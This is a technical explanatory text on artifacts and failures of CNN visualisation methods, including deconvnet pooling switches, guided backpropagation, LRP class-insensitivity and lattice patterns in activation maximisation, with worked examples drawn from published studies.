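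Spots of this kind appear only when many neighbouring all-zero windows receive similar positive values. This is likely in plain areas of a photograph, such as a clear sky, where neighbouring windows have similar contents. Strides multiply across layers, as they do for strided convolutions. VGG16 shrinks its maps only through five max-pooling layers with stride 2, so it could produce spots 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels apart.

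The evenly spaced spots are derived from these rules, not observed in an experiment. Boustany studied how ties affect training and did not examine deconvnet images. A direct test would be to change the tie rule so that it selects the last position instead of the first. In a network with 2 by 2 windows, the values in all-zero windows should then move one position down and one to the right, and the network's predictions should not change.

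Another test would reverse the order of ReLU and pooling. This changes the switches but not the forward output, because the largest of several rectified values equals the rectified value of the largest. If pooling comes first, the window above has a single maximum, the −1 in the upper-right corner. The deconvnet would put the 5 there instead, and across a region the grid would generally become irregular. The gradient is zero in both versions. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different deconvnet images, so these spots are an artifact of the method.

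Ties between positive values also affect the gradient, because the ReLU mask lets the signal through. For four equal inputs, Boustany compares the usual rule, which gives the derivative (1, 0, 0, 0), with an averaging rule, which gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Both are valid because the maximum has no unique derivative at a tie. Averaging would remove the grid from a uniform region.

Boustany notes that equal values are common on flat surfaces and around the edges of objects. Exact ties between positive values should be rarer in photographs with sensor noise than in drawings on a blank background. Ties at zero are more robust to noise, because they only require every value in the window to be negative before the ReLU.

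Boustany also compared the two tie rules in LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, using 1,000 sets of random weights. In 98.78% of cases the gradients used for training differed only by rounding error, and in the rest the differences peaked at about 0.001. The ReLU mask would produce this result if most ties were at zero, although Boustany does not test that explanation.

### Measuring the effect of pooling on gradients

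The true gradient avoids the spots from all-zero windows, but max pooling still passes it to only one position in each window. In *Gradient strikes back*, Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues (2023) measured the resulting high-frequency power (the strength of rapid variation between neighbouring positions) in the gradient at every layer of ResNet50 and VGG16.

The high-frequency power jumped wherever the gradient passed back through a layer that shrinks the feature map. Between these jumps it stayed roughly level in ResNet50, while VGG16's convolutions tended to smooth the gradient. The power fell in both networks when Muzellec and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, whose backward step divides each gradient value equally among the positions in its window. VGG16 gives the clearer comparison because it has no strided convolutions. In that network, the gradient had more high-frequency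 power after max pooling than after a convolution, and less after average pooling. The replacement also changes the network's forward values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the backward step.

Training made little difference. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same frequency profile as a trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency power than the trained version. Checkerboards appeared in the gradients of both untrained networks.

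They also remained visible in ResNet50 after Muzellec and colleagues averaged the gradients from 128 photographs. Averaging should have weakened any pattern from the pooling if switches were equally likely to fall at every position and unrelated to the arriving values. The strided convolutions in ResNet50 could explain why the pattern survived. Ties could also explain it, because a gradient recorded just below a pooling layer still includes the values in all-zero windows, which the ReLU mask removes only at the next step.

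Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of VGG16's max pooling. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every window receives the same value c and has its switch in the same relative position. At stride s, unpooling leaves one c in every s² positions, so the map's mean is c/s² and its mean square, or total power, is c²/s². The constant part of the map therefore accounts for

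(c/s²)² ÷ (c²/s²) = 1/s²

of the power, and variation between positions accounts for the rest. That share is 0 at stride 1, 75% at stride 2 and about 94% at stride 4, so most of the increase comes at the first step. In a real network, neighbouring windows at stride 1 can share a maximum, which leaves gaps elsewhere, so a stride of 1 need not remove the variation entirely.

Muzellec and colleagues regard most of this high-frequency content as noise and remove it with a low-pass filter. In a true gradient, the pattern comes from the architecture, because the network is insensitive to a slight change at any position that does not hold the maximum of its pooling window. The same pattern in a deconvnet image cannot be interpreted as insensitivity.

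Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, had earlier linked max pooling to artifacts of this kind in a different type of visualisation. They took two versions of a photograph, one shifted by 8 pixels, rotated by 4 degrees or enlarged by 10%. They optimised a sequence of images between the two so that the activity at the third pooling layer of a 16-layer VGG network changed along as short a path as possible. If the network represented the transformation simply, the sequence would show the photograph gradually moving, turning or growing. Instead, the middle images looked like double exposures and contained prominent aliasing, the false patterns that result from sampling a signal too sparsely to capture its fine detail.

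The network's convolutions all have stride 1, so Hénaff and Simoncelli attributed the aliasing to max pooling, which keeps only every second position in each direction. Sampling theory requires a system to blur a signal before it discards every second sample, and a 2 by 2 maximum does not do this adequately. They replaced it with

L₂(x) = √(g ∗ x²),

which squares the feature map, blurs it with a smooth 6 by 6 window g, and takes the square root. The gradient of this operation reaches every active position under the window, in proportion to the position's activity and its weight in g, so there is no switch. The new sequences were free of most aliasing and followed the true transformations closely. Because the replacement both widened the window and removed the maximum, the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

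### How much of the photograph the switches contain

A pooled value records a filter's strongest response in a window, and the switch records where in the window that response occurred. Suppose a feature map responds to vertical edges and holds 7s down its second column and zeros elsewhere. With 2 by 2 windows, the two left-hand windows both give 7, and their switches both lie in the second column. If the edge moves one position to the left, the pooled values stay the same but the switches move to the first column, so unpooling draws the edge in its new place. Across hundreds of feature maps, the switches can trace most of the contours in a photograph.

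*Tunnel Effect in CNNs* (de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues) tested how much of a photograph the switches alone contain. An encoder with three blocks of convolutions, each ending in 2 by 2 max pooling, processed photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. A decoder with the same layers in reverse had to reconstruct the photographs. A layer between the encoder and decoder had incoming weights that were all zero, so it could output only constants and passed no feature values to the decoder. The decoder's only information about each photograph was the switches.

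De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues used 40,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and trained the decoder to minimise the squared error of its reconstructions. Some encoders kept their random initial weights, while others first learned to classify the photographs. The table gives the root mean square error on test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Filters in each of the three blocks | Switch information, in bits per pixel and colour channel | Error with random encoder | Error with pretrained encoder |
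|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.75 | 0.1464 | 0.1545 |
| 6, 12, 24 | 1.75 | 0.1387 | 0.1464 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 3.5 | 0.1210 | 0.1156 |
| 12, 24, 48 | 3.5 | 0.1138 | 0.1206 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 7 | 0.0922 | 0.0950 |
| 24, 48, 96 | 7 | 0.0876 | 0.0915 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 14 | 0.0744 | not tested |
| 48, 96, 192 | 14 | 0.0718 | not tested |

The errors range from about 39 levels down to 18 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even the smallest networks reproduced edges well, but their colours were much duller. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues could not fully explain the duller colours.

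The network's design determines the amount of switch information. Each switch selects one of four positions, so it takes two bits. The first block has one switch for every four pixels in each of its n₁ maps, the second has one for every sixteen, and the third has one for every sixty-four. The total is n₁/2 + n₂/8 + n₃/32 bits per pixel, or a third of that per colour channel. With 8 filters in each block, this gives 5.25 ÷ 3 = 1.75 bits per pixel per colour channel. The photograph uses 8, so the switches in the two largest networks take up more space than the photograph.

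Random encoders did better than pretrained ones in five of the six designs that allow a comparison. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues suggest that training for classification favours features that carry less information about layout and background. The switches can preserve a recognisable picture even without trained features. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who trained inverse networks with different amounts of recorded information, also found that switches considerably improve reconstruction.

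The experiment shows what a decoder can recover when it is trained to do so. A deconvnet reuses the classifier's filters without such training, and its backward signal may reach only some of the switches, so its images can contain much less of the photograph than these reconstructions.

Some earlier reconstructions were ambiguous in the same way. Researchers had rebuilt photographs from a classifier's high-level activity and concluded that this activity preserved almost everything except some local spatial detail. But their decoder also received the switches. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues object that the switches alone contain enough information for such a reconstruction, so its quality doesn't prove that the activity preserved the photograph.

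A recognisable outline in a deconvnet image is weak evidence of what a unit responds to, for a similar reason. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn. Filters in the lower layers respond to any contours, including the dog's, and the switches record the positions of the strongest responses. If the backward signal reaches that part of the photograph, unpooling can place values along the contours and reproduce the dog's outline.

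The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the outline appears for units that respond to dogs than for units that do not. If, hypothetically, it appeared for 90% of the units that do and 85% of those that do not, seeing it would multiply the odds that a unit responds to dogs by only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06.

Choosing photographs that strongly activate the unit provides evidence about the unit, but that evidence exists before the backward pass begins. If the nine photographs that most strongly activate a feature map all contain dogs, nine dog-shaped visualisations may add little evidence.

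Zeiler and Fergus defend their images with their grey-square experiment, in which a feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the visualisation. This is evidence that the visualisation correctly locates the structure that excited the map. It cannot show that the particular contours in the visualisation mattered, because the square also hides the colour and texture between them. Testing the contours would require altering them while leaving the rest of the region unchanged.

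## Why the image barely changes with the unit or class chosen

The pooling switches and the record of positive ReLU inputs (the ReLU masks) stay the same whichever unit the user selects, so only the signal that starts the backward pass differs. To test how much that signal matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the switches and masks fixed, and ran each backward method from three starting points: the most active unit in a layer, a randomly chosen unit, and a random positive mixture of all the layer's units.

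The three images barely differed from one another with the deconvnet, guided backpropagation or the gradient, and they differed even less at deeper layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the switches and masks largely determine the image, so it describes an individual unit poorly.

They judged this by eye. Nie and colleagues later measured the effect on thousands of photographs and derived it mathematically for a simplified network. Their results agree with the earlier judgement for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but not for the gradient.

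### How random filters return the photograph

The simplified network has three layers: the photograph, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer of class scores. All the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance c². The network is untrained, so any recognisable picture in the backward image must come from the photograph and the procedure.

Let y(j) be the j-th patch of the photograph and w(i) the i-th filter, both written as lists of numbers. The score for class k is

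S(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ V(i, j, k) · ReLU(w(i) · y(j)),

where V(i, j, k) is the weight that connects filter i's response at patch j to class k. On the way back, each method adds up copies of the filters at each patch, multiplied by the signal from the class score, and puts the total where the patch came from:

image = (1/Z) Σⱼ Pⱼ [ Σᵢ a(i, j) u(i, j) ].

Here Pⱼ returns a patch to its position and Z rescales the result. The three methods differ only in the signal a and the filter copy u.

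| Method | Signal a | Filter copy u | Average of a | Average of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | V | w if w · y > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | (c/√2π) y/‖y‖ |
| Deconvnet | V if positive, otherwise 0 | w always | c/√2π | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | V if positive, otherwise 0 | w if w · y > 0, otherwise 0 | c/√2π | (c/√2π) y/‖y‖ |

A patch of two pixels can illustrate the main step of the argument, which is in the last column. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters be (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The four filters add up to (0, 0), but only the first two respond positively to the patch, and they add up to (2, 0), a positive multiple of the patch. Random filters behave the same way in any number of dimensions. The ReLU mask keeps the filters that respond positively to the patch, their components in other directions cancel, and the sum is a multiple of the patch.

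The signal and the filter copy are independent in this network, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. That product is zero for the gradient, because positive and negative signals cancel. It is also zero for the deconvnet, because the unmasked filters cancel. Both methods therefore give random noise. For guided backpropagation, neither average is zero, so every patch returns to its place and the image approximates the photograph. The image barely changes with the class chosen, because the rectified weights have the same average for every class.

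The derivation needs a large number of filters, so that sums come close to their averages. It also assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖ and ignores the photograph's borders. In a real photograph, patch lengths vary. The reconstruction then contains each patch divided by its own length, so it should look like the photograph with its contrast evened out, with faint regions as strong as bright ones.

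The number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that for 3 by 3 colour filters, which have 27 weights, about a thousand would keep the error below 0.1. A 7 by 7 colour filter has 147 weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528, or 1,024 times as many. A clear image therefore depends on small filters as well as the backward ReLU.

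Their experiments support this. With 256 random 7 by 7 filters and a photograph of a cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. When they replaced the convolutional layer with 4,096 units, each connected to every pixel, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 such units and a photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the image was worse than the one from a convolutional layer with only 64 filters.

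### Why the deconvnet needs max pooling

The deconvnet has no ReLU mask, but max pooling can largely replace it. Unpooling puts a filter copy where that filter responded most strongly within a window. If any response in the window is positive, the largest one is too, so the filter copies that reach a patch are mostly those that respond positively to it. The deconvnet's formula is then approximately the same as guided backpropagation's.

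When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the deconvnet's image changed from noise to a recognisable cat. Pooling had little effect on the other two methods. This also helps explain why the deconvnet failed on high-layer units when Springenberg and colleagues examined networks without switches.

Unpooling is an imperfect replacement for a ReLU mask. If every response in a window is negative, unpooling still places a filter copy there, which the mask would have removed. If several responses are positive, unpooling uses only the largest. If the four signs in a 2 by 2 window were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, one window in sixteen would have no positive response, and the average window would have two positive responses, only one of which unpooling could use. Neighbouring responses in a real photograph tend to be similar, which should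 make windows with no positive response more common.

More filters would make guided backpropagation's copy as accurate as desired but would not correct these errors in the deconvnet's copy. Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet images, although they did not test this separately. Their suggestion is compatible with the tie rule producing evenly spaced spots, since that rule decides where the unwanted copies go in windows that contain only zeros.

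Adding layers changes little if the weights are random. The signal that reaches the first convolutional layer is still approximately a set of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the same calculation applies. This requires wide layers, in which no single weight has much influence on whether a ReLU's input is positive. In a VGG16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise.

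### What training changes

Unlike random filters, many first-layer filters in a trained network detect edges, so a patch of clear sky may activate few of them and leave little for the backward pass to return. Nie and colleagues call a patch that no filter responds to a "dead zone". Later layers filter out more patches, so a trained network returns only part of the photograph.

To explain why that part is the same for every class, they examined the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG16. The weights entering two randomly chosen units had very similar histograms, both narrow bell curves centred near zero. They infer that a backward pass from any unit in this layer gives roughly the same image, F. The image for a class is then a mixture of many copies of F in positive proportions, which is F again after rescaling.

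Two steps in this argument are weaker than the derivation for random networks. A histogram shows how many weights have each value, but not which inputs they connect to. Shuffling a unit's weights would leave its histogram unchanged but could completely change what the unit responds to. The argument also depends on the backward pass being additive, but the backward ReLU makes it non-additive. If one unit sends 3 to a position and another sends −2, separate backward passes give 3 and 0, which sum to 3, while a joint backward pass gives 1. For trained networks, the claim therefore depends mainly on experiments.

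### Tests on VGG16

In the largest experiment, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the two classes' maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in a VGG16 with random weights and in a trained one. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner images.

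They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation images stayed almost the same. This shows that those two images can remain stable when the network's decision changes. The test is weaker evidence that the gradient map responds to the class in particular, because a noisy map might also change after an alteration that did not change the decision.

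A third experiment kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random weights in the layers after it. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as more convolutional layers kept their trained weights. Once all layers up to the first convolution of the fifth block had trained weights, using them in the remaining layers as well made almost no difference. The remaining layers include all the fully connected ones, which turn the features into class scores.

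The converse test randomised one layer of an otherwise trained network. Randomising the first convolution made the image blurry. Randomising a convolution in the third block gave a clean image with much of the background still visible, and randomising one in the fifth gave a clean image without the background. The early filters therefore have the greatest influence on the image.

A guided backpropagation image depends on learned weights, since trained filters determine which patches remain visible, but it hardly depends on the part of the network that distinguishes one class from another.

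Nie and colleagues obtained similar results with ResNet-50, except that its images also had a grid-like texture, whether its weights were random or trained. They conjecture that the texture comes from skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The network's strided convolutions are another possible cause, because they can produce a grid without any training.

### The disagreement about the gradient

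Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient's image barely changed with the chosen unit, but Nie and colleagues found that it changed greatly with the chosen class. The two groups used different networks and photographs, which may explain the disagreement, though their results may also be compatible.

Suppose four pixels have the gradient values (3, −3, 0, 0) for one class and (3, 3, 0, 0) for another. The magnitudes are identical, so both maps highlight the same two pixels equally strongly. But the signed values are uncorrelated, and the distance between the maps is 6. If the masks and switches mostly determine where the gradient is large, and the chosen unit mostly determines its signs, a viewer would see similar patches of noise in the same part of the photograph even though the measured distance between the maps was large. Neither group tested this explanation.

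The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues discard the gradient's signs, so a map could look insensitive to the class even when the gradient is not.

### Why different starting points converge

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same insensitivity in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. They tested LRP on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, another image classifier. For each photograph, the maps for the network's three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a fourth map made for ten classes drawn at random from its top 100.

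They attribute this to the masks, which let relevance reach only units that were active in the forward pass, and the switches, which send it only to the position of the maximum in each pooling window. As a result, the same pixels receive non-zero values for every class. They apply the same explanation to the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient.

This accounts for shared outlines, but maps that are non-zero at the same pixels can still have very different values there. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) rejects the masks and switches as the cause. The gradient supports this position, since it uses the same masks and switches but its signed values change with the class.

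Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods that modify backpropagation. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the maps were independent of the weights in later layers. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for a reference input. They explain the other methods' results by what happens when a signal is multiplied by many matrices in succession. A common form of LRP uses only positive weights, so none of its matrices has a negative entry. One such matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and it can be applied to the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which might stand for two classes.

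| Multiplications | First signal | Second signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three steps, the two signals point in almost the same direction despite their different starting points. The starting point can still affect a signal's overall size, but rescaling the map for display removes that difference. The possible signals lie within a cone that narrows at each layer. Sixt and colleagues measure this convergence by running backward passes from different starting signals and computing the cosine similarity between them at each layer.

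Matrices without negative entries produce convergence only if they also mix their inputs, as those of fully connected and convolutional layers do. The identity matrix has no negative entries, but it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged.

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation keep the negative weights, so this result does not apply to them directly. Sixt and colleagues treat their failure as a different one, in line with the account from Nie and colleagues. A calculation for random weights shows that the backward ReLU can still make signals converge, though more slowly. Let two signals have an angle θ between them, and let each pass through a wide layer of independent Gaussian weights and then a backward ReLU. The cosine of the new angle is approximately

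[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

For two signals that start at right angles, repeated use of the formula gives the following similarities.

| Layers with a backward ReLU | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Without the backward ReLU, wide random layers would preserve the angle between two signals on average, and their similarity would stay near zero. The backward ReLU makes them more similar because it removes negative values. Two signals without negative values cannot cancel each other, so they overlap. Each layer adds to this overlap, and VGG16 has fifteen ReLUs. The calculation leaves out pooling, small filters and the ReLU masks. The masks should make images from guided backpropagation even more alike, because they carry information from the same photograph into each image.

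*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends this work by describing the gradient and a family of LRP rules as distributions over weighted paths from the output back to the pixels. A map adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel, so different calculations can give the same map. For example, two paths carrying 3 and 1 produce the same pixel value as two paths carrying 2 and 2.

The paper randomised a network's layers one after another, starting at the output. The path distribution changed sharply at the first randomised layer and then stayed close to the level expected for fully random networks. Some maps, however, kept part of their structure. For one LRP rule on a vision transformer, the maps before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454 in magnitude. The maps therefore still fail, but some of the information they lose is present in the backward calculation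 before the paths are added up. The paper does not extend this result to the deconvnet or guided backpropagation.

### Subtracting what the classes share

If maps for different classes have a large common part, subtracting one from another should reveal what distinguishes them. Gu and colleagues make one LRP map for the class of interest and another for its opposite, for example by sharing the same score equally among all the other classes. They then compute

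R = max(0, R_class − R_opposite)

at each pixel. If the map for "zebra" has the values (5, 3, 2) at three pixels and the opposite map has (5, 2, 3), the result is (0, 1, 0). The first pixel has the highest value in both maps but disappears, because it does not favour "zebra" over the alternatives.

The resulting maps distinguished between classes and scored better than ordinary LRP on localisation and on a test that removed parts of the input. But the subtraction would almost always produce some difference. Both LRP maps add up to the same score, so if they differ at all, the class map must be larger at some pixel. Rescaling for display can then make a tiny difference look strong. A contrastive map should therefore be shown with the size of the difference relative to the original maps, which is 1 out of a total of 10 in the example above.

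The problem also affects methods without a backward ReLU. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, the group that includes class activation maps, produce nearly identical maps for different classes, and proposes its own contrastive correction. Activation-based methods stop at a high layer and do not pass the signal back to the pixels, so image recovery by random filters cannot explain why their maps are so similar.

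### What the switches and masks do show

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared recorded switches with centred unpooling in eight reversed networks, pairing each kind of unpooling with the backward ReLU alone, the mask alone, both, or neither. The object's edges appeared clearly only in the four networks with a backward ReLU.

They explain this by comparing the switches and masks to the phase of a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. If the amplitudes are random but the phases are correct, the edges in the image remain recognisable. Switches and masks similarly record where filters responded but not how strongly. Reversing a wave's sign shifts its phase by half a cycle, so the sign is part of the phase. The backward ReLU preserves the sign by keeping the backward signal non-negative,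 like the activity in the forward pass.

They also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output together with some of this recorded information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone. Using both lowered the error by 46% relative to masks alone and by 15% relative to switches alone. The switches carry more of the information needed for reconstruction, but the masks add some that the switches lack.

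The masks seem particularly important for separating an object from its background. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that foreground objects such as people's faces stood out in gradient and guided backpropagation images made from the deepest layers. The deconvnet, which has switches but no masks, responded almost uniformly across the photograph. Selecting another unit did not make gradients or guided backpropagation highlight another object. Both methods emphasised whatever the network had detected in the forward pass, well enough to help software cut objects out of their backgrounds.

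Such an image can therefore be evidence of something the network as a whole learned. In the experiments with partly random weights, the background disappeared only after enough convolutional layers had been trained. If a guided backpropagation image shows a dog without the lawn behind it, trained filters may well have removed the lawn, but the image does not show that the selected unit responds to dogs.

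In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much information passes through each convolutional layer of nine classifiers. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct patches of each layer's input from its output, and scored the reconstruction with R², the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder reproduces. In seven of the networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, R² was close to 1 at the first layer with filters wider than one pixel and between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer.

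Compression was the main predictor of loss. A layer loses more when its patches vary in many more ways than it has output channels. Trained filters preserved more of the patches than random filters did in some architectures and less in others. The near-perfect scores in the first layer fit the idea that a backward pass can recover much of a photograph there. The comparison is indirect because Spiridonov and colleagues fitted their decoder for the purpose, while guided backpropagation reuses the network's own filters. In deeper layers, R² measures recovery of that layer's input, not of the photograph's pixels.

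The general survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as having relatively high resolution but not distinguishing between classes. Researchers still use guided backpropagation to explain particular class scores. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity to measure how relevant each part of a signal is to a chosen score. The results for photographs do not prove that these maps are also insensitive to class, since the data and the network differ. Comparing a map with one for another class, made from the same recording, would show how much of it is specific to the diagnosis.

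## Repeated patterns in images optimised to excite a unit

Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise, with no photograph to copy outlines from, and changes the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. It adds the gradient to the image at every step, so it repeatedly adds the lattice that the network's strides and pooling produce in the gradient. The images often also contain repeated objects, such as a field of eyes or a cluster of lighthouses. These have other causes, and the usual fix for the lattice doesn't remove them.

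### How the lattice grows

Each step computes the gradient g of the unit's activity with respect to the image x and adds a small multiple of it:

x ← x + ηg,

where η is the step size. Suppose the aim is to increase the sum of the outputs of a layer with the filter (1, 1, 1) and stride 2. Because of the uneven overlap, the gradient away from the ends is 2, 1, 2, 1. With a step size of 0.01, the first step makes neighbouring pixels differ by 0.01. The gradient of this sum never changes, so after 100 steps they differ by 1.

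In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes. Any part of the gradient that changed sign at random from step to step would mostly cancel, and after 100 steps its total would typically be only about 10 times its size in one step. The strides fix the lattice's position, so its total can reach 100 times its size in one step. A lattice too faint to notice in one gradient map can therefore become prominent in an optimised image.

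Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, saw artifacts build up in this way when they optimised images to excite parts of an image generator. For one channel (another name for a feature map), 100 steps produced clear hills and trees. In general, continuing for 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the same learning rate added visible high-frequency artifacts.

The lattice does excite the unit. In the example, changing a pair of neighbouring pixels by (2, 1) raises the sum by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Changing both pixels equally, by about (1.58, 1.58), has the same overall size but raises the sum by only 4.74. The lattice therefore comes from the network's architecture, as it does in a gradient map.

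Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that optimising an image without restrictions produces mostly noise, even with a carefully chosen step size. If the optimisation runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects also appears. They think strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause of the noise but say they do not fully understand why it forms.

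### Shifting the image between steps

The lattice is fixed to the network's grid of filter positions, not to the image. Jitter uses this by shifting the image a random distance before each step and shifting the gradient back afterwards. In the example, a shift of one pixel changes the gradient from 2, 1, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 1, 2. If 50 of the 100 steps use each position, every pixel gains 1.5 and the lattice disappears. Random shifts seldom divide so evenly, but after 100 steps neighbouring pixels typically differ by only about 0.1, compared with 1 without jitter.

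The shifts have to cover the spacing of the lattice. Drawing them evenly from 16 successive positions would average out lattices with spacings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, but would only weaken the 32-pixel lattice that a network that halves its resolution five times can produce. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

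*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* compares DeepDream images made with and without shifts. Applying the network at a fixed position produced severe artifacts. Changing the position at each step weakened the artifacts but did not remove them. The paper shows this with example images, not measurements. Some of the artifacts were less regular than a checkerboard, which Odena and colleagues attribute to max pooling. They also suggest that DeepDream weakens its grid patterns by exciting many features at once and working at several scales.

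Jitter changes the optimisation problem as well as the appearance of the solution. The image has to excite the unit on average over many shifts, and that average depends equally on even- and odd-numbered pixels. The network is still more sensitive to one set than the other, so a clean image made with jitter is not evidence of equal sensitivity.

### Repetition caused by the objective

The user also has to decide what to maximise. One option is the activity of a single neuron, which is one channel at one position. Another is the activity of a whole channel, which *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) writes as a sum over all positions:

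F = Σ h(x, y, z), summed over x and y,

where h(x, y, z) is the activity of channel z at position (x, y). (The paper puts a minus sign in front because its software minimises.) Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their published images. DeepDream goes further and, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes it, activates all the units in a layer together.

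Optimising an image to maximise the sum of a channel's activations over all positions can produce a repeated pattern, even if each unit responds to one small object. Suppose a channel applies the filter (−1, 2, −1) at stride 1, followed by a ReLU, to a row of seven pixels with values between 0 and 1. The filter detects a bright spot on a dark background.

| Image | Activity at the five positions | Middle neuron | Whole channel |
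|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both images excite the middle neuron equally, because it ignores the two pixels at each end. For the channel, three spots score three times as high as one, and no other image scores higher than 6. The repetition comes from summing the five neurons' responses, since other spots in the row don't make any single neuron respond more strongly.

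Larger features do not always tile. *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position* (2015) compared images optimised for individual positions in a channel with images optimised for all of its positions together. For a simple low-level channel, the small preferred pattern combined into a large texture. For one higher-level channel, the images for individual positions were crowded with facial features, while the whole-channel images contained only one or two clear faces. Neurons in higher layers respond to large, overlapping regions, so a single face can excite many of them, and a second face might displace something else that excites them.

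Repeated objects also appear in images optimised for class scores, although each class has only one score. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that images for the class "beacon" show many lighthouses or pieces of them, while a typical training photograph shows one. It also gives the example of several ostrich heads without bodies. The update does not favour completing one ostrich over starting another. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the gradient both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and begins new ones elsewhere.

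Their network was closely related to AlexNet, whose last layers can give different positions different weights. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 instead average each final feature map over all positions before computing the class scores, so each score is a sum over positions and more copies of an object can raise it. Repetition that arises this way would be an effect of the architecture. When a user applies the channel objective to a hidden layer, by contrast, the repetition comes from the objective's sum over positions, which the network itself may never compute.

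In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, jitter did not remove the repeated objects. Heavy smoothing did, but it left a single blurry object in the centre. They therefore began with heavy smoothing and then refined the image in stages, updating the central pixels more often than those at the edge. The resulting images had far fewer duplicates, although the method does not guarantee a single object.

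### What the remedies add

Most other remedies affect all fine detail. For example, blurring the image after each step with the weights (¼, ½, ¼) turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into a constant ½ away from the ends, which removes the lattice completely. It also blurs the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, ¼, ¾, 1.

A total-variation penalty lowers the objective in proportion to the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Over ten pixels that alternate between 0 and 1, these differences add up to 9, whereas for a single edge from 0 to 1 they add up to 1. The penalty therefore suppresses a lattice much more than an isolated edge, but it also suppresses real texture. For one channel in the image generator, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that any amount of the penalty smoothed away the fine feather-like pattern characteristic of that channel.

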